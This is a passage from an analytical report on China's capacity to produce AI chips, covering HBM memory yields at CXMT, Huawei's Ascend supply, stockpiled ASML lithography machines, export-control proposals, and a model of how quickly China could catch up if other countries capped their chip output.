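CXMT could narrow the gap with its rivals despite a low starting yield. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, cites a Chinese report that Samsung and SK Hynix had yields of only 10 to 20 percent when they began making HBM3E in 2024. Neither company publishes its yields, but the industry now puts both at around 70 percent. However, CXMT has fewer stacking lines than planned because its 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

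### Huawei's memory and its unnamed suppliers

Huawei designs its own memory for the Ascend 950, called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. TrendForce reports that Huawei describes both as HBM. Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM, because the memory sits too far from the logic dies in a purported photograph of the 950PR and its speed is closer to that of phone memory. Huawei has not named the factory that makes either kind. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. This seems to conflict with Morgan Stanley's account, unless CXMT produced very little in its first month.

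TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* describes reports that Huawei is building and running DRAM plants with SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker, to secure HBM for its Ascend AI chips. Huawei denies that it operates a hidden network of factories.

Another possible supplier is XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan. In 2024 Huawei and XMC denied that they were developing HBM together, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei, chip maker Wuhan Xinxin develop high bandwidth memory chips*. Epoch AI nevertheless assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. YMTC, which makes storage chips, could also help. Its main contribution to a partnership with CXMT would be its expertise in bonding wafers together, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC partners with CXMT for HBM*.

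### The stockpile of foreign HBM

Until now, most Chinese AI chips with HBM have used South Korean stacks. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks to China in all, 7 million of them that December. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

Most of that stockpile has gone. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the 653,000 that Huawei shipped in 2025 took about 5.2 million. If a single-die 910B uses half as many, Huawei's other shipments in 2024 and 2025 took another 2.6 million. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects for 2026 need 3.4 million more stacks, some of which were smuggled in 2025. That totals about 11 million stacks, and other Chinese chip designers needed some too. Epoch AI models the stockpile as running out in 2026.

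Smugglers can replace only part of the missing HBM. Two firms, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-working chips that carried HBM, a route that SemiAnalysis believes has since closed. Grey-market buyers pay several times the normal price. Epoch AI calculates that smuggling ten times Huawei's domestic supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion, which it calls implausible. The shortage has also raised the price of finished chips. Reuters found that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had increased their prices by 20 to 50 percent.

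### From stacks to chips

A given supply of memory stacks is enough for more chips if each chip uses fewer stacks. Thirteen million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight each. The 950DT probably needs only four. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives the capacity of an HBM3E stack as 36 gigabytes with twelve dies or 24 with eight, so four stacks would provide the 144 or 96 gigabytes that the 950DT comes with.

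| Good stacks | Ascend 910Cs (8 stacks each) | Ascend 950DTs (4 stacks each) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| 4 million | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 10 million | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |

Moving to the 950DT therefore doubles the number of chips that the same memory supports. Computing power rises less, because on paper a 950DT equals half an H100 and a 910C about 0.8. Four million stacks would give 500,000 H100-equivalents if used in 950DTs, or 400,000 if used in 910Cs.

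CXMT's future supply of HBM stacks depends on how many wafers it gives to HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing the chip, so the chips for 2027 come from wafers that CXMT starts between August 2026 and July 2027. A rough calculation for 2027 follows.

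1. If capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures, CXMT starts about 385,000 HBM wafers in those twelve months.
2. Assuming 500 dies on each wafer, they hold about 193 million dies.
3. At Nomura's yield of 25 percent, 48 million of the dies end up in working stacks, which makes 4 million stacks of twelve.
4. At four stacks each, that is enough for 1 million 950DTs.
5. If 80 percent of the chips survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, 800,000 remain.

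林 cites the same total from Morgan Stanley, whose analysts expect Chinese HBM3E to supply about 800,000 AI chips in 2027. They assume a better yield, so they are probably counting fewer wafers or more memory per chip. The totals match partly by luck, but the match suggests they are about right.

The next table repeats the sum for other years and yields, in millions of 950DTs with 144 gigabytes:

| Year of sale | HBM wafers | 25% yield | 40% yield | 60% yield |
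|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 110,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2027 | 385,000 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 2028 | 725,000 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

### Memory or logic, year by year

Memory is clearly the tighter limit in 2026. TMTPost estimates that SMIC can supply 2.6 million AI chips a year, many times what Chinese HBM can support. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could produce more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if every advanced logic die SMIC could make had HBM to go with it, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Shifting wafers from phones to AI chips would not help, because Huawei would have no HBM for the extra dies.

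Logic is unlikely to become the limit in 2027. The foreign stockpile will be gone, and Chinese HBM will be enough for about 800,000 chips, or perhaps 1.3 million if CXMT reaches a true yield of 40 percent early in the year. Morgan Stanley expects more than four-fifths of the AI chips shipped in China that year to use no Chinese HBM. Those chips will need phone-type memory or foreign HBM.

Whether memory limits output in 2028 depends on CXMT's yield. At 60 percent, its HBM would support 3.6 million chips, more than SMIC can supply today, though SMIC is expanding too. At 25 percent, memory would still be the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM that year, or 2 million Ascend 950s. It expects the main constraint to begin shifting from memory to Huawei's weak logic dies. Nvidia's usable HBM supply is 73 times as large as Huawei's domestic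 supply in 2026 and will be 11 times as large in 2028. But by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from 2.7 times in 2026.

HBM may not be scarce in China by 2030. Epoch AI says that CXMT could reasonably have ten times its end-of-2026 HBM wafer capacity by then. Forecasts of CXMT's total capacity differ. Epoch AI cites analysts who expect it to triple by 2030, while Nomura gives a target of about 600,000 wafers a month, 1.7 times the present level.

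### What a limit on memory would do

While HBM is scarce, capping CXMT's HBM lines would reduce China's output of its best AI chips sooner than capping SMIC. A freeze on SMIC at its present capacity would still allow several times as many Ascend chips as China has HBM for. A freeze on HBM would take effect at once if it limited finished stacks. If it limited wafers instead, CXMT could still raise output by improving its yield. At 30,000 wafers a month and a yield of 25 percent, the calculation above gives 750,000 950DTs a year. At SK Hynix's yield of 70 percent, the same wafers would support 2.1 million.

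It is harder to say where an HBM line begins, because the early steps are the same as for ordinary DRAM. CXMT will have about 350,000 wafers a month of total capacity at the end of 2026, of which HBM takes less than a tenth. Moving another tenth of its capacity to HBM would more than double HBM output. CXMT would need extra machines for the vertical holes and the stacking, so enforcing a cap would require monitoring those stages in particular. The monitoring would also have to cover the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu, which SemiAnalysis notes are building the same capability and could do the work for CXMT.

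CXMT would lose little money under such a limit. Wang and colleagues find that ordinary DRAM made up about 99 percent of its revenue in 2025 and now earns better margins than HBM because of a worldwide memory shortage. They expect CXMT to give more wafers to HBM largely because the government wants it to. A cap would therefore mainly hinder Beijing's plans for AI.

The larger gap in a memory cap is phone-type memory, which the 950PR uses. A limit on HBM would not affect the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei will make in 2026. At 128 gigabytes each, they will carry 96 million gigabytes, as much as eight million phones with 12 gigabytes each. To limit the 950PR through its memory, a cap would have to ration the DRAM that CXMT sells for ordinary phones. Limiting the chip's logic dies at SMIC would be far simpler.

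## Could China keep expanding if foreign toolmakers stopped supplying it?

China could keep expanding for a year or two, and probably for longer if foreign engineers kept servicing the machines it already owns. SMIC and CXMT make their most advanced chips largely with American, Dutch and Japanese tools, so those three governments could try to limit Chinese output without Beijing's consent. Chinese toolmakers can now replace many of the foreign machines that etch and coat wafers, but not yet those used for lithography. However, Chinese factories have stockpiled several hundred ASML lithography machines, many more than SMIC needs for its current output of advanced chips.

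### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

Chinese chip factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from Chinese firms in 2025, compared with about 10 percent three years earlier. Beijing had aimed for 30 percent. The figures come from China's semiconductor industry association by way of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, an August 2026 review that also gives shares for most types of tool:

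| Tool type | Chinese share of purchases, 2025 | Main Chinese makers | Most advanced generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 40% | AMEC, Naura, SiCarrier | Some tools suit 5 nm |
| Deposition (coating) | Over 40% | Naura, SiCarrier | Mostly older processes |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% | SiCarrier | Older processes |
| Lithography | 18% | SMEE, Aishengna | 90 nm on sale, 28 nm in testing |
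| Ion implantation | Not given | – | – |

The average share overstates how well China could manage without foreign tools, because every wafer has to go through every type of machine, and a factory can make only as many chips as its scarcest tool allows. The shares also count spending on all processes, including old ones. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee in November 2025, McGuire judged that a factory with only Chinese tools could probably make nothing finer than 90-nanometre chips, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. *China's Chipmaking Still Crippled by US Block of Dutch Lithography* reports an estimate by the consultancy IDC that China could meet less than 10 percent of its own need for equipment at 7 nanometres and below.

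China's strongest toolmakers are in etching and deposition. Naura was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by 2025 sales, ahead of the American inspection specialist KLA, and has orders into 2027. According to War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, AMEC could already make some etching tools for 5-nanometre chips by about the start of 2024, and had sent tools to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron. McGuire's claim that American and allied firms supply all advanced etching tools therefore looks too strong, though it is probably close to right for inspection tools. SiCarrier showed about 30 tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, but that does not prove they work on a production line.

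The association's figures, as Tom's Hardware reports them, do not cover ion implantation, in which a machine fires charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. It is therefore hard to tell whether a shortage of implanters would stop a Chinese factory before a shortage of lithography machines did.

China's toolmakers are weakest in lithography. SMEE's best machine on sale prints 90-nanometre features, and no factory has used the 28-nanometre machine it announced in 2023. A newer effort is further along. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion DUV machines. SMIC uses machines of this kind, which sharpen the image with a film of water between lens and wafer, to make Ascend dies. A day later Reuters, citing a single source, identified the company as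 Shanghai Aishengna, which combines engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei.

Aishengna plans to build about five lithography machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. Aishengna's machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with several exposures. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT will use the first machines for testing. Aishengna has published no figures for the machine's speed or for how accurately it lines up one layer with the next, and late deliveries of Japanese components have held down this year's output. ASML's shares fell about 10 percent in two days on the news, according to Euronext (2026), but TrendForce's *Geopolitics & Lithography* (2026) saw no near-term threat to ASML. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* cautions that rumours of Chinese lithography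 advances, including claims of 5-nanometre capability, have circulated for years and proved false.

### The machines already in China

Chinese chipmakers owned about 343 immersion DUV machines at the start of 2026. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), a German news report from October, takes the number from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a policy group that wants governments to ban all sales of these machines to China. Of the 343, 270 are ASML's NXT:1980i, which is accurate enough for the repeated exposures that 7-nanometre chips need, and another 28 are newer and better models. The Centre does not know how many of the machines still run.

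More than half of the stockpile arrived in 2024 and 2025. The Centre estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion, about €65 million each. ASML's accounts are not detailed enough to confirm this, but McGuire also gives a figure of 90 immersion machines for 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The Dutch government has required licences for the NXT:1980i since September 2024 and still grants some. Memory makers seem to have bought well ahead of need. Dexter (2026) says that CXMT and YMTC have three years' worth of ASML machines, in the Russian technology report *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы*.

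A rough calculation gives the number of machines that SMIC needs.

1. American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a Washington think-tank report by Fedasiuk and Torres, puts the ceiling for one machine at 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. Stoppages make half of that, 1.2 million, a safer guess.
2. A 7-nanometre wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so finest need two to four exposures each. That comes to about 100 passes.
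3. One machine can therefore handle about 12,000 wafers a year, or 1,000 a month.

SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month would then need about 60 machines, less than a fifth of the national stock. China's goal of 100,000 a month would need about 100. In practice SMIC needs fewer, because simpler machines can print the coarser layers. But adding another 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, as Beijing hopes, would bring the total to about 600 machines, far more than China has.

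So lithography machines already in the country could support a large increase in AI chips, though not the whole of Beijing's plan. Many of them now print memory and older types of chip for phones, cars and appliances, and their owners would have to stop making those chips on them. Fedasiuk and Torres are more optimistic, estimating that the machines bought in 2024 alone could sustain several million 7-nanometre-class wafers, but their own figures give only about 2 million a year even if the machines never stopped.

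### Servicing, spare parts and photoresist

An immersion machine needs specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's engineers often do it on site. American rules already bar US firms and citizens from servicing any equipment in China's advanced factories. The Dutch and Japanese governments have mostly not adopted similar rules, and McGuire says allied firms still keep staff at SMIC and Huawei plants. ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance but not upgrades that would improve performance much, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*.

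McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML, though elsewhere in the same testimony he says only that a ban on servicing would "likely" cause advanced capacity "to degrade". The weaker claim has better support. American toolmakers stopped servicing SMIC's most advanced plant under the 2022 rules, and the plant has since expanded and raised its yield, though McGuire credits much of this to allied tools and maintenance. Chinese factories have also prepared for ASML's departure by hiring third-party engineers and buying parts on the grey market. If SMIC needs only 60 of 343 machines, it could take parts from the rest. Fine adjustment may be the hardest service to replace, because a slightly misaligned machine can still print older chips but would fail at the repeated exposures used at 7 nanometres.

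Some people in the industry think a servicing ban would backfire. *Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, argues that ASML's service contracts keep Chinese firms away from the machines' inner workings and the data they generate, which even the factories that run them cannot see. If ASML left, Aishengna could service the whole fleet, copy it part by part and use the data to develop its own machines. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues the opposite, that foreign servicing speeds up China's progress with its own immersion machines. Chinese engineers can already take imported machines apart, which weakens the copying argument. The data argument is harder to dismiss, but no outsider can check it. A ban is therefore fairly certain to reduce output in the first few years, but its later effect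 on Chinese toolmaking is unknown.

Factories also need photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that takes the printed pattern, and most of it comes from Japan. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the kind that immersion machines use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Even factories with Chinese-made scanners would therefore depend on foreign photoresist until Chinese chemical firms caught up.

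### The EUV programme

EUV machines would let SMIC move beyond the 5-nanometre class, but China has only a prototype. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers had completed it early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. It could generate EUV light but had not yet printed a chip. Huawei coordinates the programme, which has more than 3,000 researchers, and SMEE assembles the machine. Some of its parts come from older ASML equipment and second-hand markets, and about 100 recent graduates work on copying components. People on the project told Reuters that it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees.

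China's EUV light sources are still too weak. A brighter source exposes each wafer faster. ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts, while a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts. Another team, led by former ASML researcher Lin Nan, makes the light by firing a laser at tin, as ASML does. It converts 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light, but a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. The mirrors and wafer stage must also work together for many hours with few faults.

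Forecasts for both kinds of Chinese lithography machine differ by more than a decade:

| Source | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's targets | Domestic production before 2025 | Domestic production before 2030; chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| Reuters' sources (2025) | – | Chips by 2030 more realistic |
| Patel of SemiAnalysis (March 2026) | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
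| The bank UBS | Volume manufacturing in 2–5 years | Nothing viable within a decade |
| AI Futures Project (2026) | 2032–2038 | 2037–2044 |

Much of the disagreement is over whether success means a machine that prints one working chip or a fleet that makes millions at an acceptable cost. ASML had demonstration EUV machines in 2006, but TSMC began commercial 5-nanometre production with ASML's machines only in 2020. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* bases one estimate on that history. If the Shenzhen prototype matches ASML's machines of 2006 or 2008, and China takes the same 14 or 12 years to reach commercial EUV production, it would get there in 2039 or 2037. A second method uses the 23 years that the whole industry took, from 1997 to 2020. Counting those years from 2015, when Beijing published its *Made in China 2025* plan, gives 2038, and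 counting from 2021 gives 2044.

The same two methods give dates centred on about 2035 for large-scale commercial use of immersion machines capable of making 7-nanometre chips. UBS expects volume manufacturing of immersion machines much sooner, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, but its forecast may include machines that are good enough only for older chips. Beijing has a poor record of meeting its own targets, which CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists. The immersion machine due before 2025 went into small-scale production only in 2026.

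ASML's history may be a poor guide to how quickly a follower could develop EUV machines. Chinese engineers know which approaches failed, have stolen trade secrets and hired away staff, and can study hundreds of finished DUV machines. The state pays, so suppliers don't need to show that their parts will be profitable. AI may also help by writing the millions of lines of code that EUV machines need, improving simulations and eventually running experiments. AI Futures Project calls this a large source of uncertainty, and it could make the project's forecast dates years too late. But ASML relied on suppliers that already led the world, such as the German optics maker Zeiss, and on customers that were trying to make the most advanced chips, such as TSMC. China's equivalents are weaker. A commercial Chinese EUV machine before 2030 is very unlikely, and EUV will not determine how many AI chips China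 makes in the next five years.

### Half the tools in every new factory

Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers that add capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese firms. The rule addresses a long-standing problem, which is that Chinese toolmakers get little chance to test their machines in real production. Given a choice, factory managers buy from ASML or Applied Materials because their machines waste fewer wafers. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE has sold almost none of its 90-nanometre lithography machines. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that academics had examined the country's lithography machines, but that no chipmaker had dared to run one in its factory.

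The rule guarantees Chinese toolmakers customers and data from working production lines, but a factory with worse tools makes fewer good chips, at least at first. Factories also can't meet the rule evenly across all steps. A line can reach 50 percent with Chinese etching, coating and cleaning machines and still use only ASML scanners. Beijing is therefore redirecting the third round of its national chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, towards lithography and chip-design software. In March 2026 a group that included a co-founder of SMIC and the head of Naura called the tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and urged mergers.

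### Named firms or the whole country

The United States restricts many tool sales by customer, requiring American companies to get a licence before selling to firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Separate rules ban a narrower set of tools for all of China. McGuire argued in his testimony that the list cannot keep up. Huawei's partners run unlisted factories across the street from listed ones. SMIC describes new plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin as 28-nanometre sites, but McGuire cites evidence that they are developing much finer processes. CXMT was not on the list. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that five factories under comprehensive American controls still ranked among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker from 2022 to 2024.

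McGuire proposes banning sales to anyone in China of every machine that can process 12-inch wafers, the size used for advanced chips. American rules would also cover foreign-made tools that contain American technology until allied governments adopted equal controls. Ball (2025), a witness at the same hearing, thought the American rules for American firms were sound but that Washington had failed to bring allies into line. The two positions are closer than they look, because both men's main example is ASML's immersion machines, whose export the Dutch government controls. American rules covering all of China would do little to stop sales of those machines unless the Dutch government agreed or Washington applied its rules to exports from the Netherlands.

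The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and servicing machines they already have. According to @lithos_graphein, the Senate's version would ban selling immersion machines to anyone in China. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match the rules before Washington imposed them. In July, congressional leaders moved three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

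Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the act at a trade ministers' meeting on 30 November. The EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, and that Europe's own rules allowed no leakage, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The last claim is hard to accept unless "leakage" means only illegal sales, because the Centre counted 89 machines sold in 2025, after the Dutch licence rule took effect.

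Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his approval was the last one needed to attach three export bills to the final package, whose text was due within days. It is unclear whether the package will keep the servicing ban. For now, the rules on ASML's sales and maintenance are essentially those that McGuire criticised.

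### Three cases

AI chip output could keep rising for some time after factories stopped growing, because CXMT can raise its memory yield and SMIC can move wafers from phone chips to AI chips.

| | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool sales continue | Grows (fairly sure) | Grows (fairly sure) | Grows (likely) |
| Sales stop, servicing goes on | Grows (fairly sure) | Grows more slowly (likely) | Holds or grows slowly (unsure) |
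| Both stop | Holds or grows a little (unsure) | Falls or holds (unsure) | Falls, unless Chinese scanners work (very unsure) |

If foreign toolmakers keep selling under today's licences, SMIC's plants and CXMT's memory lines will keep expanding. The speed depends more on yields, engineers and the half-domestic rule than on access to machines. The five-year forecast is a little less certain because demand for Ascends could fall if Washington allowed large sales of Nvidia chips.

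If ASML stopped selling machines to China but kept its engineers there, expansion in the first year would change little, because China already has most of the machines it needs for that year. Over three years, SMIC could move scanners from older processes to the 7-nanometre class, CXMT could do the same for the extra steps that HBM needs, and Chinese firms could supply much of the etching and coating equipment. Inspection equipment might then become the tightest limit, because only a quarter of spending on it goes to Chinese firms, mostly for older processes. By the fifth year, growth would depend on whether Aishengna's machines could print 7-nanometre chips in quantity. UBS's projected dates allow for that, but AI Futures Project's do not. McGuire, who wants stricter controls, accepts that China may be able to keep its present 7-nanometre capacity "for the foreseeable future" if servicing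 continues.

No country has lost both at once for this kind of machine, so the third case rests on judgement. An Ascend takes about eight months to make, so most of the chips finished in the first year would come from wafers SMIC had started before the cut-off. CXMT's rising HBM yield could even raise total output. After that, scanners would begin to fail or drift out of alignment. Beijing would probably protect AI chips first by closing older lines and using their machines for parts. AI chip output might then hold for two or three years while China's supply of ordinary chips shrank. McGuire makes the stronger claim that the machines cannot run without ASML, in which case output would fall sharply within about a year. If @lithos_graphein is right, the fall would be temporary, and China would end up with its own lithography industry sooner than if ASML had stayed.

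## What would happen if the cap left Chinese factories out?

If chipmakers in the rest of the world held their output at the 2026 level while China's doubled every year, Chinese factories would match them in a little over four years. China would need about seven years to own as much AI computing power as everyone else, because other countries would still be adding chips. A cap of two or three years could therefore leave China out without much reducing the American lead in hardware, but a longer cap or a complete halt to production outside China could not. These estimates depend mainly on how fast Chinese output grows, which forecasters know little about.

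### When Chinese output would catch up

Suppose that a cap holds factories outside China at an output of W a year, measured in H100-equivalents. Chinese factories start at C a year and multiply their output by g each year, so after t years they make C × g^t. The two sides are equal when

C × g^t = W

Dividing by C and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(W/C) ÷ ln(g)

If W is 20 times C and Chinese output doubles each year, t is 3.00 ÷ 0.69, or 4.3 years. If output grows 50 percent a year (g = 1.5), t is 7.4 years, and if it triples each year, t is 2.7 years.

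Mistakes in W or C matter much less than mistakes in g because of the logarithm. If the true ratio were 40 instead of 20, China would need only one more doubling.

With the cap in place, China could catch up. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, China would fall further behind even if it doubled its output every year, and a ratio of 20 would grow to 61 after five years. With W frozen, the ratio would instead fall below one in that time.

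### What the 2026 figures give

Epoch AI's estimates, set out earlier, are 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in 2026 and roughly 1.1 million from all Chinese designers. Nvidia's figure is about 21 times as large, so Chinese output would take 4.4 years to match it if Chinese output doubled annually. If including Google, AMD and other designers raised W by half, China would need another seven months.

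The estimate for C is less certain, since about 44 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026 comes from chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Without those chips, Huawei would make about 500,000 H100-equivalents instead of 880,000. If other Chinese designers depend on foreign memory to the same degree, C is closer to 0.6 million, which adds about ten months.

The weakest input is g. Several ways of estimating it give different answers:

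| Basis | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|
| Huawei's output in H100-equivalents, 2025 to 2026 | 1.5 |
| Huawei's output in chips, 2025 to 2026 | 1.9 |
| Huawei's output, 2026 to 2028, with only Chinese memory left by 2028 | 1.25 |
| Tenfold growth in wafer capacity, 2026 to 2030 | 1.8 |
| The same, with HBM yield rising from 25 to 60 percent | 2.2 |

The third row adds Epoch AI's 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028 to an unchanged output of Ascend 950PRs, which do not need HBM. The fourth row roughly matches what Beijing hopes for in logic wafers and what Epoch AI thinks CXMT could achieve in HBM. The evidence suggests annual growth by a factor of between 1.25 and 2.2, so doubling every year is near the top of the range. Forecasters have missed by more than that over a single year, as SemiAnalysis did when it expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026.

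Growth would also probably slow before China reached parity. Matching Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents would take 46 million Ascend 950s a year. At a 35 percent yield, SMIC would have to make about 195,000 wafers a month for them, more than three times its present advanced capacity. If all the chips were 950DTs, CXMT would need to make about 770,000 HBM wafers a month even at a 60 percent yield. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT's total output, including ordinary memory, would be 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. Huawei could use less HBM by getting more arithmetic out of each memory stack, as Nvidia does, or by using slower phone memory in more of its chips. Still, 4.4 years is closer to the shortest plausible time to parity than to the most likely one, and parity would come later if foreign toolmakers stopped supplying China.

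### Catching up in installed stock

A country's AI developers use chips from earlier years as well as this year's. The stocks of chips at the end of 2026 can be estimated in three steps.

1. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, chips less than a year old make up 70 percent of the stock (1 − 1/3.3).
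2. Nvidia and the Chinese designers will add about 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which implies a total stock of about 35 million.
3. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. China therefore has about 3.5 million H100-equivalents and other countries 31.5 million.

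China starts closer to parity in stock than in output because its companies bought so many foreign chips. It still takes longer to get there. The stocks are equal when

S_C + C × (g^t − 1) ÷ ln(g) = S_W + W × t

where S_C is the stock in China at the start and S_W the stock elsewhere. The second term on the left adds up everything Chinese factories make over t years. The equation has no tidy solution, but trial and error gives these results, in years:

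| Growth factor | Equal yearly output | Equal stock, output capped outside China | Equal stock, output halted outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

These figures assume that chips never wear out. At a growth factor of 2, a five-year chip lifetime would shorten the time China takes to reach an equal stock under a cap from 6.9 years to 6.2, because more of the old chips are outside China.

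The last column describes a complete halt, with W at zero. China's yearly output is then larger from the first day, so the only gap left to close is in the stocks. Chinese factories would need 25 years to close it if they never expanded beyond their 2026 output, and about four if they doubled their output every year.

Well before the stocks are equal, the two policies have very different effects. The next table gives China's stock as a percentage of the stock in the rest of the world, if Chinese output doubles every year:

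| Years from now | No cap anywhere | Output capped outside China | Output halted outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 7% | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 5% | 11% | 26% |
| 3 | 4% | 15% | 46% |
| 5 | 2% | 36% | 167% |

After three years of a cap, China's relative position would be only slightly better than it is today, whereas a three-year halt would take it almost halfway to parity.

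China's starting stock of AI chips is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. China therefore has at least 5.5 percent of the chips by number, and would have 22 percent in the very unlikely case that it also held all of the other 3.36 million. Even with 22 percent, China would reach parity under a halt only about six months earlier.

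Imports could change the stocks faster than Chinese factories can. If Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in a year, they would almost double China's stock, counted in H100 equivalents. McGuire calculated that China's own factories could not supply that much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A government that capped its own factories but kept selling to China would lose its lead much sooner than the tables suggest.

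### The effect of better chips

The model assumes that W stays constant in H100-equivalents. If a cap limited only the number of chips, Nvidia could keep its lead by making each one more powerful. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but their total computing power falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. Huawei's output in H100-equivalents triples over those two years, so Nvidia's must grow about eightfold. Nvidia makes 2.25 times as many chips, and better designs make each one about 3.5 times as powerful on average.

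With the same figures, a freeze that began in 2025 would have had these effects by 2027:

| Rule outside China | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2027 |
|---|---|
| No cap | 2% |
| Number of chips frozen, designs free to improve | About 4.5% |
| Numbers and designs both frozen | About 16% |

A limit on numbers alone would thus leave Huawei about where it started, and computing power outside China would still grow about 3.5 times in two years. As long as China is outside the cap, governments cannot avoid a trade-off, because the more tightly they limit their own computing power, the faster China catches up.

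Freezing designs would also stop the gap between individual chips from widening. Nvidia's B300 is seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in low-precision arithmetic. If American designs stayed where they are and Huawei kept to its roadmap, that lead would fall to about 3.4 times over the 960 and 1.7 times over the 970 in late 2028. Huawei could then build powerful systems from fewer chips, with less wiring between them. Its total output would rise much less than the performance of each chip, since the larger chips need more silicon.

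Even a cap measured in H100-equivalents would miss some improvements in chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6 times in a year in which raw computing power rose only 2.6 times. Newer chips must have made each unit of arithmetic about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. If designers outside China could repeat that every year under a cap, China would have to increase its output by 80 percent a year to keep its relative position in this work. One year's figure is weak evidence for a trend, but it is a reason to include limits on memory and connection speeds in any freeze on designs.

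### The case that an incomplete cap defeats itself

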